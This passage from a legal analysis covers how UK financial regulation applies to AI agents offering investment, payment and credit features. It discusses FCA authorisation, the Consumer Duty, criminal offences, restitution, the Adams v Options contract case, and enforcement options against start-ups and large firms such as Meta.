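### What an AI applicant has to show

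Albu presents the FCA's November expectations about autonomy, risks and controls as applying to regulated firms. Applicants for authorisation should expect the FCA to ask them about the same subjects.

**Autonomy** is easiest to explain one function at a time. TLT's *FCA publishes landmark Mills Review into AI and retail financial services* summarises the Mills Review's five-role scale, which starts with AI as a tool that a person operates. A case officer needs more detail than a label from that scale, such as "consultant". The application should describe what the agent can read and change, how much it can spend, when it must ask the user, and what happens if the user does not reply.

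The risks the applicant lists should follow from those facts. An agent that reads web pages can encounter hidden text written to mislead it. For an agent that only reads fund documents from a database, that risk is lower, and outdated documents are a greater concern. Stating that AI may be biased or inaccurate would not show that the applicant understands this product, because the same could be said of any AI product.

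A control works in real time only if it can stop an action before it causes harm. A monthly review of conversations can find bad advice, but it can't reverse a payment the agent made three weeks earlier. A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* highlights the need for controls on both the model and the system in which it operates. For a payment agent, training the model to refuse suspicious requests is a control on the model. A spending cap in separate software is a control on the system, and it still works if someone tricks the model.

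A control that works well on a normal day can fail under stress. Suppose Bosun places sell orders, and five employees each check 30 unusual orders an hour, or 150 in total. If share prices fall sharply and 4,000 users' agents propose to sell, checking all the orders would take almost 27 hours. The employees would either approve orders without reading them or leave customers unable to sell while prices moved. An applicant could plan for this by setting a level at which Bosun stops placing orders and sends users directly to the broker, having first confirmed that the broker can handle them.

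Bosun's users might all sell at once because they rely on the same model. A&O Shearman notes the Mills Review's concern that shared models and suppliers could produce herding and common points of failure across the financial system. A start-up can't solve that problem, but it can test how similar its agent's suggestions are across a thousand invented customers, and slow down transactions if they are moving in the same direction.

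The applicant also needs to show that it can stop the agent without cutting users off from the rest of the service. Bosun's provider could show this by disconnecting the model during a test and checking that users could still see their investments, cancel orders and reach a person. A recording of that test would be more convincing than a policy saying that the company has an off switch. Such a switch is easier to design at the start than to add later. CMS's *FCA Mills Review* (2026) makes the general point that integrating regulation into the development phase avoids costly reverse engineering.

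### Obligations after authorisation

The FCA tells firms on its general AI page that the Consumer Duty and the rules on senior managers already apply. A&O Shearman reports that both remain in place after the Mills Review.

#### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty requires a firm to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Its rules cover product design, price and value, customer understanding, and customer support. It applies to payment firms as well as firms authorised under FSMA.

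The Consumer Duty requires more than holding the right permission, as version 5 of Bosun shows. A credit broking permission would make it lawful to introduce Rachel to a lender. But if Bosun has data showing that using her savings would be cheaper and still steers her to the consolidation loan, the harm is easy to foresee, and the provider could be in breach of the Duty. The provider would also need to check how customers fare after using the feature, because a count of completed applications would include harmful loans as successes.

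According to FinTech Global's *FCA targets AI governance and off-channel messaging*, the FCA supports AI but requires firms to monitor customer outcomes closely. For an agent, that could mean comparing results for people with low incomes, poor health or little confidence with technology against results for everyone else. It could also mean checking that a user can withdraw the agent's authority as easily as they gave it.

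Under the investment rules, a firm giving personal recommendations must also collect enough information to judge whether an investment is suitable, and explain its recommendation. An agent that answers from one sentence about the user will usually have too little information to judge suitability.

#### Senior managers and bought-in models

The FCA can take action against a senior manager who did not take reasonable steps to stop the firm breaking FCA rules in the part of the business they are responsible for. Jessica Rusu said in a Reuters story, republished by The Star in December 2025, that the FCA would use these rules on senior managers to hold bosses responsible for wrongdoing.

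A senior manager needs to know what the agent may do, which tests it passed and who can stop it, but does not have to understand every calculation inside the language model. Suppose the manager responsible for Bosun approves a new model without asking for test results, and it begins recommending unsuitable funds. Their failure to ask would be strong evidence against them. The case against them would be much weaker if they had required tests, followed up the failures and kept the feature off until engineers fixed them.

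The firm keeps this responsibility even if it buys the model from a large developer. Its contract needs to provide notice of model changes, access to relevant records and time to switch suppliers. It also needs a tested fallback model. Formal operational resilience rules require payment institutions and account information businesses to identify important services and set a maximum tolerable disruption. Most small investment advisers are outside these rules but still need adequate systems.

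#### Complaints and redress

An authorised firm normally has eight weeks to send a final response to a complaint. For most complaints about payment services, it has 15 business days, or 35 in exceptional cases. If the customer is still unhappy, they can take the complaint to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable, and can order a firm to pay compensation of more than £400,000. After a small free allowance, the firm also pays case fees, even for complaints it wins. One faulty update affecting hundreds of customers could therefore be expensive even before the ombudsman awards any compensation.

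The Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay up to £85,000 if an authorised investment adviser fails and can't meet a valid claim. It does not cover the failure of a payment institution. A provider that advertises Bosun as "FCA regulated" should explain what protection each function has, because Rachel could reasonably assume the whole app has the same cover.

Customers can't sue for damages just because a firm breached the Consumer Duty. They can rely on the breach in a complaint to the ombudsman, and some other FCA rules do give private individuals a right to sue.

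### The good practice paper

The FCA's most detailed publication on how licensed firms should use AI is *AI in financial services*, published on 19 October 2026 and updated on 1 December. The House of Commons Treasury Committee had asked for practical guidance by the end of the year. *Law & AI* (LawFuel, 2026), an article from the law firm Latham & Watkins, explains that firms had found it hard to apply general rules to new uses of AI. It identifies the FCA publication's main subjects as the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience.

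The clearest message on agents, as O'Hanlon reported on 30 November, is that firms need to set limits that protect consumers. A limit such as "act in the customer's interests" is too vague to test. The user can understand, and the firm can enforce, a limit such as "Pay only these four companies, never more than £200, and ask again after 30 days".

The paper also warns about overreliance on AI providers, according to O'Hanlon's *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (2026). This is a particular problem for agent start-ups, many of which depend on one provider for the part of the product users care about most. A second provider helps with outages, but it helps less with overreliance if nobody at the company can judge either model's work.

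The examples are useful evidence of what the FCA will look for, but they are not new rules, and a small adviser does not have to copy a control designed for a bank. Latham & Watkins advise firms to compare each use of AI with the examples and keep evidence of how they meet the FCA's expectations. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, says governance has to distinguish between uses because each introduces different risks. For example, an agent that sorts incoming emails does not need the same controls as one that chooses investments.

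Firms may have less time to adapt than the word "guidance" suggests. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect the FCA to take supervisory and enforcement action over failings it found at more than 200 financial companies. This is a prediction, not an announced enforcement programme, but an applicant would be unwise to submit controls that the FCA has just described as poor practice.

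### What the FCA's testing services provide

The FCA's AI Lab offers firms several kinds of help. The Supercharged Sandbox provides computing power, data and tools for early experiments. AI Live Testing is for firms that are ready to use a system in the UK market and want to work with the FCA on how they test and monitor it. In November 2026 the FCA (2026) also launched a collection of real examples of AI adoption across financial services.

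None of these services is a licence. Bosun's provider could test fund recommendations on invented customers in the Supercharged Sandbox without FCA permission, because nobody would receive advice as an investor. If it offered the same recommendations to 500 real people by way of business, it would need permission, even if it called them testers, charged them nothing and had joined AI Live Testing.

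The FCA can give a new firm restricted authorisation for a live trial through its older Regulatory Sandbox. The restrictions might limit the number of customers or the amount each can invest. They make it easier for the firm to show that it has enough resources, but it still has to meet the Threshold Conditions for what it will do in the trial. The firm has to ask the FCA to lift the restrictions before a full launch.

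Some forms of FCA help give limited protection. If the FCA gives a provider individual written guidance, and the provider follows it in the circumstances it covers, the FCA will treat the provider as having complied with the relevant rule. In a few sandbox tests, the FCA can also state in a letter that it does not expect to take enforcement action if the firm keeps to agreed terms. Neither form of help binds a customer who brings a claim or covers a function added later. An encouraging conversation with the AI Lab gives much less protection, so a provider that intends to rely on the FCA's view should ask for it in writing and describe the product fully.

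Business Quarter reports that the FCA is also directing technology companies to its pre-application support, which is probably the best place to start for a company that mainly needs to know which permission to seek. At the planned Agentic Policy Sprint, companies and policymakers will discuss how agents should fit into the market. Stan reported in November that companies could register their interest, though the FCA had not set a date. Taking part could help a provider influence future policy, but it would not authorise a product that is ready to launch.

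## What can happen if an agent is launched without permission

A provider that launches an agent without the permission it needs risks prosecution, a court order to stop, and claims from its users. Banks and brokers that deal with the agent can also lose money, even if they have the right permissions themselves.

### What the regulators have signalled

Albu reports that in November the FCA said it has powers to intervene where businesses offer regulated services without authorisation, and will use them if necessary. According to Stan, the aim is to guard against scams and make sure consumers can get support and redress.

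FintecDaily reports that the FCA asked technology companies that are planning agents to talk to it. The FCA did not name a company, set a deadline or announce a case. By early December, no UK regulator appeared to have announced enforcement action against the provider of a personal AI agent.

The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, did name a company, Meta. On the day Muse launched, the CMA (2026) disclosed that it had discussed the product with Meta for several weeks, and that Meta had made its terms and conditions fairer as a result. The CMA is still reviewing how Muse works in practice, and wrote that it "will not hesitate to act to protect UK consumers" if it has concerns. With the other DRCF regulators, it has also set up an online form where people can report problems with AI agents, including those involving payments and financial services. Conversations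 with an agent are private, so these reports could give the FCA evidence that it would struggle to find itself.

### Offences and penalties

An unlicensed agent provider could commit three offences under the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000* and another under the Payment Services Regulations. To convict a provider of breaching the general prohibition, the prosecution does not have to prove that the provider knew it needed permission.

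| Offence | Provision | Maximum penalty | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying on a regulated activity without being authorised or exempt | FSMA, section 23 | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence |
| Falsely claiming to be authorised or exempt | FSMA, section 24 | Six months in prison, a fine, or both | The same |
| Communicating an unlawful financial promotion | FSMA, section 25 | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | The same, or a reasonable belief that an authorised firm had prepared or approved the content |
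| Providing payment services without the right status | Payment Services Regulations, regulation 138 | Two years in prison, an unlimited fine, or both | All reasonable precautions and all due diligence |

The two-year maximums apply in the Crown Court. In a magistrates' court, the maximum prison sentence under section 23 or 25 is six months. Under section 400 of FSMA, a director or manager is also guilty of a company's offence if they consented to it or if it resulted from their neglect.

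The defence of reasonable precautions is demanding because the provider has to prove that it took "all" of them. It would suit a company that took legal advice on an accurate description of its agent, tested the agent before launch, and switched off any function as soon as it went beyond its intended limits. A company could hardly rely on the defence if its own logs showed hundreds of fund recommendations a month and it did nothing about them.

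The extra defence for promotions will rarely help with text that a model composes. A provider can reasonably believe that an authorised firm approved a fixed panel about a fund, but not a sentence the agent has just written.

Section 24 is easy to overlook. If a user asks whether the service is regulated and the agent wrongly answers "yes, by the FCA", the provider may have held itself out as authorised. Giving the agent a fixed, accurate answer to that question takes little work.

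The FCA can fine a licensed firm without going to court, but it has to prosecute or bring a civil claim against an unlicensed business that breaches the general prohibition. The maximum penalties for the unlicensed business are harsher than those a licensed firm faces for most rule breaches, but the FCA has to do much more work to impose them.

### Injunctions and restitution

A civil claim is usually more practical for the FCA than a prosecution. The FCA only has to prove its case on the balance of probabilities, and it can ask the court to stop the activity without waiting for a criminal trial.

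Under section 380 of FSMA, the court can grant an injunction if there is a reasonable likelihood that someone will breach a requirement of the Act or repeat an earlier breach. The FCA could therefore go to court before launch if a company announced a feature that clearly needed permission and refused to apply. The court can also order a business to put a breach right, and can freeze its assets so that money remains for customers.

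Under section 382, if a business has profited from a breach or its customers have lost money, the court can order it to pay the FCA a just amount. The FCA then distributes the money as the court directs, so customers can be compensated without suing individually. Suppose an unlicensed agent earned £40 in commission on each of 2,000 orders, and users lost an average of £2,500 per order. The court can take into account both the provider's £80,000 income and the users' £5 million losses.

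The court can order restitution from the business and from anyone "knowingly concerned" in the breach. That can include someone who knew what the business was doing but thought it was lawful. In the Avacade litigation over unlicensed pension introductions, the High Court ordered two companies and their directors to pay about £10.7 million. A founder who designs an agent's investment feature could therefore be personally liable.

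The FCA has similar civil powers under the payments regulations.

### Contracts that a customer can undo

The Act also gives customers rights that do not depend on the FCA bringing a case. Under section 26, an unauthorised business cannot enforce a contract against a customer if it made the contract in the course of regulated activity. The customer can recover what they paid under the contract, along with compensation for any loss from having parted with the money.

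If an agent charges £10 a month for investment advice it has no permission to give, a user can claim back the subscription under section 26. The section helps users of a free agent much less, because they have paid nothing under the contract.

Section 27 creates a much larger risk because it applies to contracts made by authorised firms. If a customer makes a contract with an authorised broker because of something an unauthorised third party said or did in breach of the general prohibition, the broker cannot enforce the contract, and the customer can recover their money from the broker even if the broker did nothing wrong.

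Section 28 lets the court uphold the contract, or let the firm keep the money, if it considers that just and equitable. In a section 26 case, the court must consider whether the unlicensed business reasonably believed it was acting lawfully. In a section 27 case, it must consider whether the licensed firm knew about the third party's breach.

Section 30 gives customers similar rights over contracts that result from unlawful promotions. A message that encourages a user to open an investment account could therefore make the resulting contract unenforceable against the user, even if the message contains no advice.

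#### The lorry driver's pension

The leading decision on section 27 is the Court of Appeal's *Adams v Options UK Personal Pensions LLP* (2021). Russell Adams had a debt to pay and a pension worth about £52,000. He answered an advertisement about releasing cash from pensions and spoke to CLP, an unlicensed business in Spain. CLP encouraged him to move his pension to Carey, a licensed company since renamed Options, and use it to buy leases on storage units in Blackburn. The leases cost £52,500, and by January 2017 their market value was £15,000.

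Carey had tried to protect itself through its paperwork. Its agreement with CLP barred CLP from giving advice on the pension. Adams signed forms confirming that Carey had given him no advice and was only carrying out his instructions, and that he had obtained his own advice about the investment. Adams lost his argument that Carey had broken its duty to act in his best interests.

He still won under section 27. CLP had given advice on investments by recommending the new pension, and filling in much of the application form helped to make it an arranger of the deal. The Court of Appeal found it enough that CLP's arrangements had "causal potency", meaning that they played a significant part in bringing the deal about. It rejected a test based only on whether the deal would have happened without CLP.

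The court also decided that "knew" in section 28 means actual knowledge, which helped Carey because nobody had shown that it knew CLP was breaking the law. But the court still refused to let Carey keep the money. According to TLT's *Court of Appeal allows appeal against SIPP provider that used unregulated introducer*, the court reasoned that a licensed firm may accept introductions from unlicensed businesses but takes on the associated risk.

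Carey had warning signs. About 580 of its clients had bought storage units within six months, most of them through CLP, and these investments produced about a fifth of its income in 2011. The regulator had also published a warning in 2010 about one of the people running CLP, but Carey did not find it until May 2012. Carey then ended its relationship with CLP, but went ahead with purchases for customers, including Adams, whose pensions it had already set up.

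#### £8,000 that is now worth £5,500

Suppose Bosun's provider launches version 3 without a licence. Bosun recommends the Harbour Global fund to Rachel and, with her approval, sends an order for £8,000 to a licensed broker that has agreed to work with the app. Two years later, the investment is worth £5,500.

Rachel could claim against the broker under section 27. Bosun's advice and its order were both part of an unlicensed regulated activity, and both led to her contract with the broker. If the court granted no relief under section 28, the calculation might be:

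1. Rachel recovers the £8,000 that she paid.
2. She can ask for compensation for being without the money. If she would have left it in savings at 4%, that is about £650.
3. She gives up the investment, and the broker can sell it for £5,500.

Rachel receives about £8,650, and the broker is about £3,150 worse off before legal costs. She does not have to sell the fund first and claim only the £2,500 fall. A second judgment in the Adams case supports this approach. Guildhall Chambers' *Hand Down of Supplemental Judgment 30 July 2021* (2021) explains that Adams was entitled to compensation with no deduction for any value left in the storage units.

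If the fund had risen to £9,500, Rachel would keep her investment. Only the customer can choose to undo the contract, so the broker bears any loss when the market falls but doesn't profit when it rises.

Rachel has a weaker claim against Bosun's provider. The app was free and the £8,000 went straight to the broker, so section 26 gives her little or nothing to recover from the provider. She might have a negligence claim, but a start-up may be unable to pay. The Financial Ombudsman Service could not normally hear a complaint against an unlicensed company. Her lawyer would probably advise her to claim against the broker, which could then try to recover its loss from the provider.

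The broker's best response would be to ask the court for relief under section 28. Its chances would depend heavily on how Bosun had connected to the broker. A broker that gave Bosun a technical connection, paid it £40 for each order and received 2,000 orders would look uncomfortably like Carey. A broker would have a far better case if Bosun had used Rachel's browser and password, and the broker had no agreement with the provider and no way to tell that software had placed the order.

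If Rachel had chosen the fund herself and used Bosun only to place the order, the broker could argue that any breach had little influence on her. Section 27 might still apply, because placing the order can itself be unlicensed arranging, but a court would have less reason to make the broker cover losses from a fund she chose.

### What banks and brokers should do about it

Simmons & Simmons' *Adams SIPPs from the cup of victory* (2021) warns that the *Adams* decision could affect every FCA-regulated firm that, without giving advice, sets up investments for customers of unlicensed introducers. A share-dealing platform that opens a connection for AI agents could be such a firm. 4 Pump Court (2021) points out that a licensed firm may not control an introducer's operations or even know about them in detail.

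A clause in which the agent provider promises not to give advice, like the one Carey had, is therefore weak protection. An indemnity is better, but only up to the amount that the company giving it can pay. If a broker took 5,000 orders from a start-up's agent and lost £3,150 on each, it would need to recover almost £16 million from the start-up.

The broker can learn more by asking the agent which fund to buy, letting it place a small order, and comparing its behaviour with the provider's description. The broker should also check the provider's status on the FCA's register and search the FCA's Warning List for the provider and its directors. It needs to repeat these checks after the connection goes live, since a model update can turn an agent that compares funds into one that recommends them.

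If a broker disconnects an agent because it suspects unlicensed advice, it must also decide what to do with orders the agent has already sent. Completing them automatically would repeat one of Carey's mistakes. The broker could pause each order and ask the customer what the agent told them, but a pause can cause a loss if prices move.

Other firms face different risks:

- **A bank that only makes the payment.** Section 27 does not normally cover payment services, so Rachel could not usually use it to reclaim the £8,000 from the bank she paid it from.
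- **A bank that opens a savings account.** Section 27 does not apply to accepting deposits. Rachel could withdraw her savings in the usual way.
- **A lender.** If an unlicensed agent introduces a borrower, the lender may be unable to enforce the loan. It can ask the FCA for permission to enforce it, under a separate procedure for consumer credit. Without that permission, the borrower would generally have to return the sum borrowed but could avoid the interest.

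Banks already worry about paying for mistakes that begin on someone else's platform. FintecDaily reports that David Postings, the chief executive of UK Finance, wants technology platforms to share the responsibility and cost when their AI helps a fraudulent transaction go through. Banks also fear that losses will multiply once agents use customers' money to buy pensions and funds. Section 27 gives this concern a basis in existing law, although for investments the firm at risk is the one that sells or arranges the product, which may not be the bank that sends the money.

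### The FCA's record outside the perimeter

The FCA most often responds to unlicensed business with a public warning. It published more than 2,200 warnings about unauthorised firms and individuals in 2024. Many concerned scams, so the figure is a poor guide to how the FCA would treat an AI company with a genuine product.

The FCA's cases against financial influencers ("finfluencers") are more relevant because these influencers reach large audiences through social media. In May 2024, the FCA charged nine people, including several reality television personalities, over an unauthorised foreign exchange trading scheme promoted on Instagram. In June 2025, it led an international week of action against finfluencers. The UK part included three arrests, seven cease and desist letters and 50 warnings, which the FCA expected to result in more than 650 takedown requests to social media platforms.

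These cases show that the FCA will prosecute over ordinary-looking social media posts. They were easier to investigate than an AI agent would be. An Instagram post is public and the same for everyone who sees it, and the person who made it is often in the UK. An agent may give 10,000 users different answers in private, and the most useful records are on the provider's servers.

#### HTX

HTX, formerly Huobi, is a cryptoasset exchange based outside the UK. The FCA started High Court proceedings against it in October 2025 over unlawful promotions to UK consumers, and announced the case in February 2026. By then, the rules on crypto promotions had applied for more than two years, and the FCA had warned consumers about the exchange.

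The FCA said that HTX had an opaque structure and that the people who ran its website had hidden their identities. The FCA needed the court's permission to serve the proceedings abroad and by unusual means. It also asked social media companies to block HTX's accounts for UK users, and asked Google and Apple to remove HTX's app from their UK stores. HTX had restricted new registrations from the UK, but existing customers could still log in and see its promotions.

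This case shows that the FCA is willing to sue a foreign business over promotions alone, even if winning money from it would be difficult. But the FCA may take a long time to sue, and a popular agent could gain millions of users in the meantime.

#### Social media platforms

Until recently, the FCA dealt with social media companies mainly over content that other people had posted. It can ask a platform to take down an unlawful promotion, but FSMA gives it no general power to order its removal. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with several kinds of illegal content, including content that amounts to an offence under sections 23 to 25 of FSMA, but Ofcom enforces that Act.

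The FCA has achieved more through sustained pressure on technology companies, without first having to win a case against them. In 2021, after the FCA had pressed it about scam advertisements, Google began requiring many UK financial advertisers to show that they were FCA-authorised. Facebook, Twitter and Microsoft committed to similar policies later that year.

If Meta's own agent, Muse, recommended a fund, Meta could not describe the recommendation as a user's post that it had failed to remove.

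### Which tools work against a large company abroad

Meta would find it much harder than HTX to ignore a court, because it has UK offices, employees and advertisers and wants to keep selling products in the country. Both companies have their headquarters outside the UK, but that is little help to the FCA in deciding how to deal with them.

| Tool | Foreign exchange with hidden operators | Large technology company with a UK business |
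|---|---|---|
| Public warning | Useful to some consumers, but easy for the exchange to ignore | Embarrassing, and likely to alarm its banks and partners |
| Requests to app stores | Can make it harder to reach new UK users | Unlikely while the two sides are still negotiating |
| Injunction | Difficult to serve and enforce | Probably effective, especially against one feature |
| Restitution | Difficult to collect | Possible to collect, but may be small if few users lost money |
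| Prosecution | May never bring anyone to court | Possible against the company, but slow, and difficult against managers abroad |
| Pressure on licensed partners | Limited if it does not need UK banks | Very effective if the agent needs access to accounts or brokers |

An injunction is probably the FCA's best court remedy against a large company. It could require Meta to switch off fund recommendations in the UK without blocking the rest of Muse. But the judge would need a clear description of the unlawful function, and the company would cite the FCA's own position on general-purpose chatbots in its defence.

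The FCA's influence over the firms an agent connects to may matter more than court action. An agent needs licensed firms to cooperate before it can read UK accounts through open banking or place orders through a UK broker's official connection. The FCA supervises those firms and can ask why they connected an unlicensed agent. A bank or broker may then disconnect the agent long before a court hears the case. This pressure works poorly on an agent that only gives advice, because it can recommend a fund without a partner firm.

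The CMA can fine companies for breaching consumer law, a power the FCA lacks here. Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF’s quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026) puts the maximum fine at 10% of annual global turnover. Meta's revenue in 2024 was about $164 billion, so its theoretical maximum on that basis would be more than $16 billion. Launching an agent without an FCA licence does not automatically breach consumer law. But if a company misled people about what its agent could do or who would bear a loss, the CMA could act without proving that the company needed one.

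### Two readings of the November warning

The FCA's warning can be read as preparation for a case. It appeared within hours of Muse's UK launch, which *Meta's Muse launch in Britain puts AI agents under UK regulatory spotlight* (The News International, 2026) describes as its immediate context. Eight days earlier, the regulators had complained to ministers that some developers were not engaging early or openly. Meta had also declined to use the FCA's sandbox. A company that launches a regulated feature now will struggle to claim that nobody told technology companies about the perimeter, and a prosecutor could use the warning to challenge a due diligence defence.

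The FCA may instead want companies to talk to it before they add financial features. This fits its AI Lab's offer of help, the planned policy sprint and the lack of a deadline. It also fits the case of Meta, which is holding back the riskiest functions while it negotiates and is therefore an unattractive target for a first case.

The FCA has used this approach before. Its speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* describes "acting before legislation catches up" and gives buy now, pay later as the example. That product took about six years to come inside the regulatory perimeter. Before it did, in 2022, the FCA used consumer contract law to get four lenders to change terms it considered potentially unfair. The CMA's discussions with Meta over Muse's terms followed much the same pattern.

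The warning as it stands is better explained as pressure to engage, especially for large companies. The FCA would risk a lot by testing an unclear boundary against a well-funded opponent while it is still considering whether to review that boundary. Law360 reports that lawyers expect a crackdown on AI failings, but that report concerns financial companies the FCA already supervises.

A first case is more likely to involve a smaller provider whose conduct existing law already covers, such as one whose agent sends trading instructions to paying subscribers or takes commission for placing orders in funds. The FCA has won cases about similar conduct without having to decide when a general-purpose chatbot becomes a financial adviser. The risk to a large company would rise sharply if it switched on account access or investment features in the UK without permission or a licensed partner, because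 the FCA could then ask a court to stop a specific function.
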